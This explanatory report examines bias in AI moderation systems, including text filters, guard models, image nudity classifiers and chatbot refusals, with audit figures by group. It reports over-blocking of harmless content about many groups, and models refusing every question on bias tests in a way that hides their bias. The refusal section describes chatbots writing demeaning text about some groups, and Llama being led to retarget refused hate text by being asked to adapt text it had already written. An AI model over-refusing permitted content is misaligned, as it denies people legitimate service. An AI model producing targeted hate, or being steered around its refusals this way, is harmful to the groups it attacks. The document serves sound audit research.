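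OpenAI has openly acknowledged bias in its moderation classifier, including in its 2026 information for developers. Markov and colleagues warned in their paper that the classifier might give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her". Customers can learn from such warnings what to look for, but not how many harmless sentences the filter will block.

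Overall accuracy figures do not show whether a filter makes more mistakes about some groups than others. OpenAI's 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives the larger model an F1 score of 82.9% on the company's own moderation test. Two filters could share that score but make their mistakes about different groups. To compare them, a customer would need the error rates for each group, the number of sentences tested and the threshold. Outsiders can measure the error rates if they have access to the filter and enough labelled text. Most of what the public knows about bias in commercial filters comes from such audits.

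## Which groups do text filters over-block or fail to protect?

Text filters most consistently over-block harmless text about gay people. Some also block a lot of harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim or disabled people, though results vary by service and test. Filters often miss hate that contains no slurs, including hate aimed at these groups. Newer guard models have some of the same faults, but the most striking figures come from a test that cannot separate bias from differences in the text.

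### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues ran their audit of commercial services between March and August 2024. They tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective on four collections of English text. Civil Comments contains long online comments, and HateXplain contains short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit. SBIC contains real posts that imply something demeaning about a group. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences that demean a group without using slurs.

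In each cell below, the first figure is the false positive rate and the second is the false negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / about 54% |
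| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The last figure for OpenAI is a correction. The paper prints 33.2%, but the service's 70.3% accuracy on the same sentences implies a false negative rate of about 54%. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers gives 56%.

Every service blocked at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. The words that contributed most to these mistakes included identity terms such as "gay" and "jews", along with slurs and ordinary insults such as "coward". On ToxiGen, most services erred mainly by missing hateful sentences. Perspective missed three-quarters of them, though it blocked almost none of the harmless ones.

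Google's service over-blocked the most on all four collections. The researchers gave it 200 hateful and 200 harmless ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, and it flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. They report similarly severe over-blocking of text about disabled people.

One possible explanation is that Google's service also returns scores for subjects that are not harmful in themselves, including health and religion, as Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues point out in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024). Counting those scores as signs of hate would make a lot of text about disability or Judaism look hateful. However, Hartmann and colleagues tried different combinations of Google's categories in their earlier audit, and the service still over-blocked. They could not entirely rule out a mistake of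 their own.

For the other services, the group with the worst results depends on the test set. On Civil Comments, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective had their worst results in separating hateful from harmless text when the text was about LGBTQ people, and their second worst when it was about Black people. On HateXplain, the same three services had their best or nearly best results on text about LGBTQ people. A developer who tested a filter on only one of these sets could easily misjudge which group gets the worst results.

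Some of these services have changed since the audit. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Perspective is now deprecated and that platforms are replacing it with language models. OpenAI's newer moderation model is dated September 2024, a month after the researchers finished their experiments. The 2024 figures are therefore more useful for understanding how such filters fail than for helping a developer choose one today.

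Companies can also change their systems without telling anyone. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly ran Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues through OpenAI's moderation service and several language models. They found unannounced changes in what the models refused, which a single audit would have missed.

Whether a sentence is flagged can depend as much on the service as on the wording. For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups and ran them through seven systems, including Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. The systems scored identical sentences very differently, especially when the sentences were about certain groups. One cause is how the systems treat slurs in positive sentences. According to the University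 of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, Mistral's service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that called the group "great people", while other systems gave more weight to the praise.

### What changed when only the identity term changed

Hartmann and colleagues also ran counterfactual tests, replacing a term for a dominant group with one for a marginalised group. They used about 25,700 sentence pairs made from templates and 9,190 pairs made from real HateXplain posts.

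LGBTQ terms raised the hate score for every service and in every sample. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. The broader LGBTQ label raised it by an average of only 0.05, so a filter may treat a sentence about a gay man quite differently from one about "LGBTQ people".

Terms for women and Black people had small effects on scores. In Amazon's service, Muslim and Jewish terms strongly affected the scores of harmless sentences but not those of hateful ones, which were probably already high. The tests included too few sentences about disabled people to support a conclusion.

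OpenAI's service showed the least bias in these swaps, but identity terms such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were still among the words that contributed most to its mistakes. Both results can be true because the swaps measured a term's average effect across many sentences, while the word analysis covered only sentences the service had got wrong.

In the swaps, Muslim terms did not sharply raise the scores from Google's service. The researchers had expected them to, because the service blocked so much harmless text about some groups. The scores may have depended on related words such as "Islam", which the swaps left in place. A developer who tested only a short list of group names would miss this kind of bias.

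### Why the swaps showed little bias against Latino terms

In most samples, terms for Latino people got slightly lower hate scores than the corresponding terms for White people. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few hateful texts about Latinos, so the filter did not learn to associate terms for them with hate. If so, the filter would let through harmless sentences about Latinos but also many hateful ones, which is a serious weakness.

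Other results from the audit fit this explanation. The services often missed hate against Latino and Asian people, and Microsoft's was the worst. The words "latin" and "asian" were also among those that made some services more likely to pass hateful posts. But the companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether such examples were scarce.

A swap measures the difference between two terms' scores, so the result also depends on the comparison term. "White" may have a raised score because it often appears in racist writing. If so, a Latino term could score no higher than "white" and still score higher than a sentence that named no group. Comparing both terms with a neutral word such as "local" would help separate these effects.

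### Hate without slurs

The services performed worst on hate that cannot be identified from individual words. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur and names no race, but a human reader would immediately recognise it as racist.

Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the hateful texts that each service missed and attributed 19% to 28% of these misses to implicit hate of this kind. In another 8% to 15%, the writer referred to the group indirectly or with an altered spelling. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" also made services more likely to let a hateful sentence through.

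These mistakes help explain how a filter can both over-block a group and fail to protect it. A filter that relies heavily on the word "gay" will block harmless sentences that contain the word and miss hateful ones that do not. The researchers found both problems for LGBTQ people.

The filters performed relatively well for women in these tests. In their earlier audit, Hartmann and colleagues concluded that developers had mostly corrected the bias against women but not the bias against LGBTQ people and people of colour. The two audits used some of the same services and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

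### Guard models and mentions of Central Americans

Guard models with public weights are easier to audit because researchers can run them on their own computers. Stranisci and colleagues tested three of these models, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, on web sentences that mentioned a gender or a regional origin. They found these sentences by matching words and by looking up the gender and birthplace of named people.

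The table shows the share of sentences that each system flagged. The first column is for the pretraining filter that removes any text containing a word from a list of sexual vocabulary.

| Who the sentence mentions | Sexual word list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
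| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |

Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences about Central Americans, compared with 26.2% of sentences about all the other regions combined. The researchers conclude that the systems over-flag sentences about Central Americans, transgender people and women. These figures alone don't establish this, because they are percentages of all the sentences in the sample, harmful or not.

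These rates cover only sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had already flagged. The researchers also ran the guard models on 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same web pages, and each model flagged only 1.5% to 4.2% of them. The table therefore cannot show how much ordinary text about Central Americans a guard model would block.

Sentences about different groups also entered the sample for different reasons. Nearly all the sentences about Central Americans contained a listed sexual word, and only 0.2% contained a listed slur. Among sentences about Western Europeans, fewer than half contained a sexual word and 15.1% contained a slur. Much of the text about Central Americans may have come from pornography or escort advertisements, but the paper does not report what kinds of sites the sentences came from.

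But the word list does not explain the whole gap. Llama Guard flagged at most 14% of the Western European sentences that contained listed words, assuming that every Western European sentence it flagged contained one. For Central Americans, the share was about 96%. The list ignores context, so the same words may have appeared in explicit advertisements for one group and in ordinary prose for the other. Alternatively, Llama Guard may flag the same sexual content more readily when it mentions a Guatemalan than when it mentions a Belgian. The researchers could have tested this by changing only the nationality in each sentence, but they did not.

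The swaps on commercial services give some reason to suspect that the content of the Central American sentences raised their scores. If filters had learned to treat Latin American origin itself as a sign of harm, Latino terms would probably have raised scores in the swaps too. But the swaps measured hate scores from different filters, while most of the Central American sentences contained sexual words.

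For gender, differences in sexual vocabulary could explain much more of the gap. If all of Llama Guard's flags fell on sentences with a listed word, it would have flagged 50% of such sentences about transgender people and 44% of those about cisgender people. Those rates are much closer than the rates across all sentences, which were 38.1% and 21.5%. Under the same assumption, the rates for women and men would be 49% and 41%. The remaining gaps could reflect bias or further differences in content. The pattern also varied among gender minorities. Llama Guard flagged sentences about non-binary people about as often as those about men, and MD-Judge flagged them less often.

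Repeated text could make the results look more certain than they are. The published margins of error treat each sentence as independent, but one website can supply many nearly identical sentences. If a few sites supplied most of the Central American mentions, the 95.9% would mainly reflect how Llama Guard treats those sites.

The two linguistics students who judged 500 of the sentences would have kept 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. This supports the claim that guard models flag a lot of text that people would accept. But the students were deciding whether to remove text from training data, not whether a chatbot should be allowed to produce it. One student, for example, kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. The sample also favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed, so it probably exaggerates how often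 the systems are wrong. The paper does not break down the students' judgements by group, so those judgements cannot show whether guard models make more mistakes about Central Americans or transgender people than about anyone else.

### Film plots and television episodes

Most test sets contain tweets or online comments, but people also use generative AI to write stories, so Proebsting and colleagues added summaries of films and television episodes to their audit. They tested Perspective, Llama Guard, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, and Claude with a moderation prompt from Anthropic.

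The researchers used films' age ratings instead of hiring raters. If a film is rated suitable for 13-year-olds, a short summary of its plot should be suitable too, so they counted any flag on such a summary as a mistake. This method works only for measuring over-blocking. A film for adults can have an innocent summary, so a high age rating does not show that a filter should block the summary.

The researchers linked films to groups using Wikipedia categories and similar lists. The largest dataset, of online comments, already had human-assigned identity labels. For three other datasets, they searched for identity terms. This search was at least 93% accurate for each of the nine groups when checked against the human labels on the comments.

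They measured bias by dividing the false positive rate for a group by the false positive rate for the whole dataset:

speech suppression = FPR(group) / FPR(all texts)

If a filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless texts about women and 2% of all harmless texts, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the filter over-blocks the group more than average. The ratio makes it easier to compare strict and lenient filters, but it doesn't show how often they wrongly flag texts. A filter that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless texts about women and 0.2% of all harmless texts also has a ratio of 1.5, even though it wrongly flags a tenth as many.

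The filters blocked harmless text that mentioned seven of the nine groups more often than average, with some variation between services. The seven were women, men, non-White people, White people, LGBTQ people, non-Christians and disabled people, while the other two were straight people and Christians. Most groups can be above average because the average includes many texts that mention no group. Mentioning an identity seems to increase the risk of a wrongful block, even for groups that rarely face discrimination. An audit that compared only women with men would miss this shared effect.

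Filters blocked text about different groups for different reasons. They tended to associate disability with self-harm or health, and both gay and straight identities with sexual content. They flagged text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. A developer who blocks every category that Google's service reports, including health and religion, would make some of these mistakes even if the scores were accurate.

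The services made fewer mistakes on film plots and other longer texts than on tweets and comments, but they often flagged violence in television programmes suitable for teenagers. Flagging violence complicates comparisons between groups. For example, a film about Jewish characters may be about the Holocaust, and a filter that blocks all violence would block its summary even if the word "Jewish" had no effect. The film-maker would still have reason to complain, but the developer would need to correct how the filter treats violence.

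### Reclaimed slurs

A word list cannot distinguish a reclaimed slur from an insult, but a language model might be able to. Chance and Chang tested this on the 300 posts that members of the targeted communities had labelled for Chance and colleagues. They compared four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's service) with four general-purpose language models, and included Perspective as an older baseline.

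None of the systems agreed well with the community members. Cohen's kappa between a system's verdicts and the raters' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. The result for OpenAI's service is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in one place as returning only scores and in another as writing explanations.

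WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it mainly to judge chatbot conversations. The researchers gave it social media posts and recorded whether it classified them as harmful requests. Llama Guard's mistakes are stronger evidence of over-blocking, because it flagged many reclaimed posts as hate even though its taxonomy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people.

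The systems did best on the slur against women and worst on the slur against Black people. Chance and Chang argue that Black users therefore bear more of the harm. But the raters also agreed most about the slur against women and least about the anti-Black slur. When raters barely agree, the majority label depends partly on who was on the panel, and even a good filter cannot match it reliably. Some of the difference in performance may therefore come from the labels.

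The comparison was also unfair to the filters in one respect, because the raters assumed that each post's author belonged to the targeted group, while the filters had only the text. Chance and colleagues had earlier compared Perspective's scores with the raters' separate answers about insiders' and outsiders' posts. For the anti-gay and anti-Black slurs, the scores were closer to the answers about outsiders. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if outsiders had written them, which puts group members' own posts at risk of being wrongly blocked.

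Adding a rule can make a filter more lenient without making it more discerning. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy allowing reclaimed slurs, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The filter's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the study, but the lower scores made it more likely to let real insults through.

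### African American English

There is little recent evidence on whether commercial filters over-block African American English. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers could learn this bias from raters' labels, but they trained those classifiers themselves and did not test commercial services.

In a partial update, Hartmann and colleagues read 928 harmless texts that the five services had flagged. They attributed 7% of Amazon's and OpenAI's mistakes to dialect, along with 6% of Microsoft's, 5% of Perspective's and 1% of Google's. For every service, they attributed more mistakes to identity terms in neutral sentences than to dialect, from 6% for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft.

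These are shares of each service's mistakes, so they do not show how often a service wrongly flags the dialect. That also depends on what share of the harmless texts were in dialect, which the paper does not report. For example, dialect texts that accounted for 7% of the wrongful flags would be wrongly flagged at three and a half times the average rate if they made up 2% of the harmless texts, but at less than the average rate if they made up 10%.

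Google's 1% is a share of all the service's wrongful flags. The service blocked so much harmless text for other reasons that dialect could have caused many wrongful flags and still made up a small share. Researchers could measure the bias directly by asking speakers of the dialect to write harmless messages in both African American English and standard English, then comparing how often a filter flags each version.

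Better evidence would also require knowing who wrote the text, because dialect bias mainly affects people because of how they write, whatever the subject. Stranisci and colleagues cite research that considered the writer and found that harmful-speech classifiers performed worst on text by gender-queer authors, whom they were supposed to protect.

### Languages other than English

These audits mainly tested English, as did most of the research they build on. Hartmann and colleagues mention earlier tests in languages such as Hindi and Arabic, in which moderation systems often performed worse than in English. They did not run such tests themselves, so the error rates they report may not apply to a customer whose users write in Hindi.

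Markov and colleagues reported that only about 5% of the training samples for OpenAI's 2022 classifier were in languages other than English, which is one reason to expect it to work less well in those languages. The largest data mixture in their experiments contained about 219,000 texts. If 5% of those were non-English, about 11,000 texts had to cover every other language and every category of harm. A language with 100 of those texts might have had only a few examples of hate.

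Active learning can make such a gap harder to close. A classifier that handles Swahili poorly may give hateful Swahili posts low scores, so raters rarely see them and the next version has few examples to train on. Random samples would eventually include some, but hateful text is so rare that raters would have to read many harmless posts first. The developer could instead set a quota of posts to label in each language, if it hired raters who could read those languages.

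Translation is cheaper, and Alibaba used it to extend Qwen3Guard's training data. But translated examples mostly teach a filter what English-speaking users find hateful. They are unlikely to include an insult that exists only in Swahili, or an ordinary Swahili word that has become a slur in one region. Translated test sentences would leave out the same insults, so a high score on them would not reveal this weakness.

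### Stereotyped text

A stereotype can be harmful without being hateful. For example, a chatbot might politely state that women are bad at mathematics. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could detect both stereotypes and hate. They combined 12 English datasets totalling 46,781 texts, about 70% of which were biased on at least one of nine grounds, such as gender, race or nationality.

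Llama Guard 3 was the only guard model in the test. The researchers put their own definition of bias in the prompts, so the results did not depend only on Meta's usual policy. Without examples, Llama Guard 3 missed 44% of the biased texts and wrongly flagged 18% of the unbiased ones. With ten similar examples in each prompt, it still missed 36% of the biased texts.

It did much better on hate than on stereotypes. Three of the datasets contained only biased texts, so there were no harmless texts to flag and precision was perfect. The share of texts it caught can therefore be calculated from the published F1 scores:

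share caught = F1 / (2 − F1)

By this formula, Llama Guard caught about 67% of the texts in SBIC and 68% in a dataset of implicit hate, but only 34% in CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of stereotypes. Its F1 score was 0.36 on StereoSet and 0.17 on BBQ, two other stereotype datasets, compared with 0.90 on explicit hate in HateXplain. Many of these texts are sentences that researchers wrote or adapted for testing, so a chatbot's own stereotypes could be easier or harder to detect.

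Other models caught far more of the biased texts. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, missed only 5% of them when given ten examples, but it also flagged 56% of the unbiased texts. DeBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, missed 5% of the biased texts and flagged 23% of the unbiased ones. It learned from other texts in the same 12 datasets, so it might do worse on new material.

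The models were also consistently worse at detecting bias based on nationality or physical appearance, and they had particular trouble with text that targeted two characteristics at once. One trained model's miss rate was up to 44 percentage points higher for texts about both gender and sexual orientation than for texts about only one of them. Someone who belongs to two targeted groups may therefore get less protection than the results for either group suggest.

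Llama Guard detected almost none of the stereotypes about gender and jobs, with an F1 score below 0.01 on all four sets of sentences that test for them. But it is debatable whether a filter should block such sentences, because there is nothing wrong with a story in which a nurse is a woman. If a chatbot makes every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man, the bias is in the pattern across many stories, which a filter that checks one story at a time cannot detect.

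## Are image filters and chatbot refusals biased too?

Nudity filters wrongly flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men, and chatbots refuse the same insulting request more readily for some groups than for others. The filters' mistakes remove harmless pictures, but refusing to write an insult protects the group it would have targeted. Refusals can also hide a model's biases from researchers.

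### How a filter removed women from DALL·E 2's training data

OpenAI trained its 2022 image generator, DALL·E 2, on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company first filtered out violent and sexual images. For each category, OpenAI wrote a definition, gathered a few hundred images that did and did not fit it, and trained a classifier on them.

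Raters then labelled more images, which OpenAI selected in two ways. To reduce over-blocking, raters checked images the classifier had flagged. OpenAI set the threshold so low that most of these images were harmless, which spared the raters some harmful material. To reduce under-blocking, OpenAI searched for images similar to harmful ones the classifier had missed. This search probably exposed raters to more harmful images, but OpenAI gives no figures.

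The final filter was also strict, because OpenAI could teach a model new things later but would struggle to make it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

To see what the filter had changed, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced almost only images of men. OpenAI then compared the captions before and after filtering and found that the word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

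OpenAI suggests two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifier may also have been biased. OpenAI does not estimate how much each contributed.

The caption counts alone don't explain the missing female executives. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still make up 48% of their combined count afterward. The filter may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the generator may have exaggerated a small imbalance.

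OpenAI corrected much of the imbalance by reweighting the remaining images. Its example is a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Two cats then remain for every dog, and counting each dog twice during training restores the balance. To do this without listing every affected group, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data. Each image's weight was

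weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data therefore got a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories of image and not just copy the filter's decisions.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values. But reweighting cannot restore the images the filter removed. If a filter deleted most pictures of women swimming, for example, the generator would train more often on the remaining pictures of women but still learn little about female swimmers.

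For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this reduced the bias against generating women, but does not give a figure. An early version of DALL·E 3 tended by default to draw people who were young, White and female, so loosening the filters did not by itself produce a balanced mix of people.

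### Nudity filters and harmless pictures

Some of the newest work on image filters raises concerns without measuring error rates. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered a hypothetical filter for sexually explicit images. They feared it would remove pictures of drag performers and transgender people regardless of context, and that the people affected would be unable to find out why. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes earlier research which found that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash moderated content about women more strictly than content about men, and that violent images of men were easier to generate than similar images of women.

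In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024), Leu, Nakashima and Garcia tested three "not safe for work" (NSFW) classifiers on about 11,000 captioned images from the web and a similar number of everyday photographs. They treated every image as harmless, so any flag counted as a false positive.

| Classifier | Web images: women / men | Everyday photos: women / men | Web images: lighter / darker skin | Everyday photos: lighter / darker skin |
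|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% / 0.2% | 0.8% / 0.2% | 0.7% / 0.1% | 0.5% / 0.2% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% / 0.7% | 5.1% / 0.8% | 8.4% / 1.9% | 2.4% / 1.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5's safety checker | 5.5% / 4.1% | 1.2% / 1.2% | 5.2% / 1.6% | 1.6% / 0.7% |

The widest gap was for the classifier from LAION, an organisation that compiles large collections of web images. On the web images, it flagged women 28 times as often as men. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures that contained no people. Stable Diffusion's checker, which replaces a flagged picture with a black image, treated women and men almost identically on the everyday photographs.

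Some of the web images may really have been sexual, because software had collected them with few restrictions. If more of the sexual ones showed women, the first column exaggerates the bias. The everyday photographs are better evidence, and LAION's classifier still flagged women in them six times as often as men. Leu and colleagues did not measure how much sexual material the classifiers missed, because they had no reliable set of such images and saw ethical problems in downloading one.

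The researchers also looked for the parts of each picture that had triggered a flag. For two of the classifiers, they hid random areas and recorded how the score changed, much as SHAP hides words in a sentence. LAION's classifier responded mainly to faces, especially women's. In one picture it reacted to a woman's face even though the man beside her was wearing much less. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those men looked feminine or did not conform to gender norms, which gives some support to the workshop participants' fears. Stable Diffusion's checker also sometimes wrongly flagged sausages and doughnuts.

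All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often. This result is less certain, partly because the web images included only 1,048 pictures of people with darker skin, of which LAION's classifier flagged about 20. The published rates also don't separate skin tone from gender. For gender alone to explain the gap in LAION's classifier, women would have to appear in only about 7% of the web images of people with darker skin, compared with 43% of those of people with lighter skin. Such a large difference seems unlikely, so gender probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

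A higher false positive rate for lighter skin could also mean that a filter recognises nudity less well on darker skin. Early filters measured how much of a picture was skin, and differences in skin colour and lighting could mislead them, as *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) explains. To test this, researchers would need to measure how often a filter misses nudity on different skin tones.

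### Who decides what is sexual?

A filter's categories can treat men and women differently before anyone labels an image. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, has separate categories for exposed female breasts and exposed male breasts, so a developer can block one and allow the other. *SHIFT* (2026) counts a picture as inappropriate if NudeNet detects either, or an exposed foot or armpit.

Commercial filters may also score how sexually suggestive, or "racy", a picture is, a judgment that depends much more on the rater. Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft for The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023). Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute photograph showing how to perform a breast examination as explicitly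 sexual, with 82% confidence.

One of the journalists then ran something close to a counterfactual test with photographs of himself. He scored below 22% on Microsoft's tool when he was bare-chested, 97% when he wore a bra, and 99% when the bra was beside him. The tool had apparently learned to treat the bra as racy. Microsoft said its initial investigation did not suggest that such mistakes were disproportionately common for women. The journalists' examples are striking, but they chose the photographs themselves and did not publish error rates that could settle the disagreement.

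Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told The Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training photographs. They might see a man exercising as fit and a woman exercising as racy. Alternatively, the raters may have lived in a more conservative country. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Mitchell nor the companies offered evidence of who the raters were.

One company's labels can also shape another company's filter. To train DALL·E 3's output filter, OpenAI first labelled each generated image according to whether its text filter had flagged the prompt. Many labels were wrong because an unsafe prompt can produce a safe picture. OpenAI then relabelled the images using raciness scores from a Microsoft service, and chose the score threshold by manually checking 1,024 images. On OpenAI's tests, false positives fell from 16.9% to 9.6% and detection of racy images rose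 from 83% to 90%. If the Microsoft service had the bias the journalists reported, OpenAI's filter could have learned it, but OpenAI does not report error rates by gender.

The test sets also depend on someone's judgement. For *UnsafeBench* (2024), three of the researchers labelled 10,000 images as safe or unsafe. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) measures sexual content with a newer nudity classifier, which was trained on 100,000 synthetically labelled images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) instead collects ratings of the same generated images from people of different genders, ages and ethnic groups. A developer can use such ratings to check whose judgements a filter matches most closely.

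A gap between nationalities may come from the material rather than the filter, as in the tests on text about Central Americans. According to DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), Google's software rated search results for "Brazilian women" or "Thai women" as racy more often than results for "American women". *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a report that 20% of captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. Even an accurate sexual-content filter would remove many of the pictures with those captions, which would leave fewer images of Latina women for training the generator.

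### Refusing the same request for different groups

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tests whether chatbots protect some groups more than others. The researchers chose 800 harmful requests from the dataset behind WildGuard that could be aimed at any group, such as a request for a blog post arguing that a group does not deserve good education or healthcare. They inserted the names of 41 groups into each request, producing 32,800 prompts. The versions of each request differed only in the group named.

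The researchers sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They sorted each response as a refusal, a partial refusal (which gives the harmful text with a disclaimer) or full compliance. Software and the models themselves did most of the sorting. Two people checked this sorting and found that it was reliable for refusals but often confused partial refusals with full compliance.

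| | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans, in the top three for every model | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists, followed by atheists and Christians |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexual people |

Unlike the other models, GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference between gender groups. The other rankings were broadly similar across models, but the nationalities near the top alongside Mexicans included Chinese people and Iranians for GPT-4o, and Ethiopians for Llama and Gemini.

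In many cases, the target made no difference. The published counts imply that GPT-4o refused 430 of the 800 templates for all 21 nationalities, and that Llama refused 292. The size of the overall difference can be estimated with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0, when the target makes no difference, to 1, when it completely determines the type of response:

*V* = √[χ² / (2*N*)]

Here *N* is the number of prompts, 2 is the number of response types minus one, and χ² measures how far the responses depart from those expected if the model treated every group alike. From the researchers' figures, *V* is 0.33 for gender and 0.23 for nationality in Llama, compared with 0.04 and 0.17 in GPT-4o. Responses do differ between groups, but all four values are well below the maximum of 1.

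The researchers also tested Gemini with its output filter off and with the filter set to block only the most probable harm. They report that the filter had no significant effect on the overall mix of responses. But with the filter on, *V* rose from 0.19 to 0.28 for gender and from 0.16 to 0.22 for nationality, so the filter may have widened the differences between groups. They ran each test only once, and repeating the tests would show whether this pattern holds.

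### Why more refusals can mean more protection

Every request in this experiment was harmful, so the right response was always to refuse. In one pair of prompts, a model refused to write stereotypes about Mexicans but wrote them about French people, failing to protect the French.

Taoists had the least protection of any religious group, even though they are a small minority in most countries. A developer might defend some inequality on the grounds that an insult to a persecuted minority can do more damage than an insult to men, but that does not easily explain the result for Taoists. A simpler explanation is that the models saw few attacks on Taoists in safety training, though Khorramrouz and Levy did not examine the training data.

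Unequal protection can also hurt the better-protected groups. The researchers took harmful text that Llama had written about one group and asked it to adapt the text to a group it had refused to target. In one case, Llama turned a fake news report blaming Taoists for global conflicts into one blaming Jews. Two annotators reviewed 500 attempts and judged 94% and 85% of them successful. They disagreed mainly when Llama changed the target but softened the text. The researchers tested only Llama this way.

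Equal refusal rates are not enough, since a model could achieve them by writing insults about everyone. The researchers recommend that models judge the content and intent of a request, whichever group it names. They tested no harmless requests, so their results do not show whether the models also refuse too many legitimate questions about Jews, Muslims or transgender people. Like text filters, a model that reacts mainly to the group's name would probably block harmless requests about some groups and allow harmful ones about others.

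### Does it matter who is asking?

A chatbot might also refuse a harmless question because of who appears to be asking, which would give that person worse service. Two 2024 studies, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* and *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, examine whether chatbots wrongly refuse users with different personas. Khorramrouz and Levy cite both, but their own experiment changed only the target of the request, so it doesn't test this.

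In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hirota, Boone and colleagues gave chatbots a photograph of the supposed user and then asked for something unrelated, such as a short story. In a sample of these requests, none of the five models they checked refused, whatever the user's apparent gender or race. This is reassuring only for innocuous tasks, and a question about medicines or weapons would be a harder test. The researchers also did not vary nationality.

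### When a refusal hides bias

Hirota and colleagues designed their method because earlier tests can miss bias in models that refuse to answer. Those tests give a model a picture of a person and ask, for example, whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. If the answer is "secretary" more often for women, the test records bias. Refusing to guess is sensible, but a model that refuses every question gives the same response for women and men, so it can look unbiased even if its output in other tasks is stereotyped.

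The researchers sampled 300 prompts from each of four such tests and counted refusals by hand, including answers such as "Unsure".

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83% | 100% | 80% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% | 61% |
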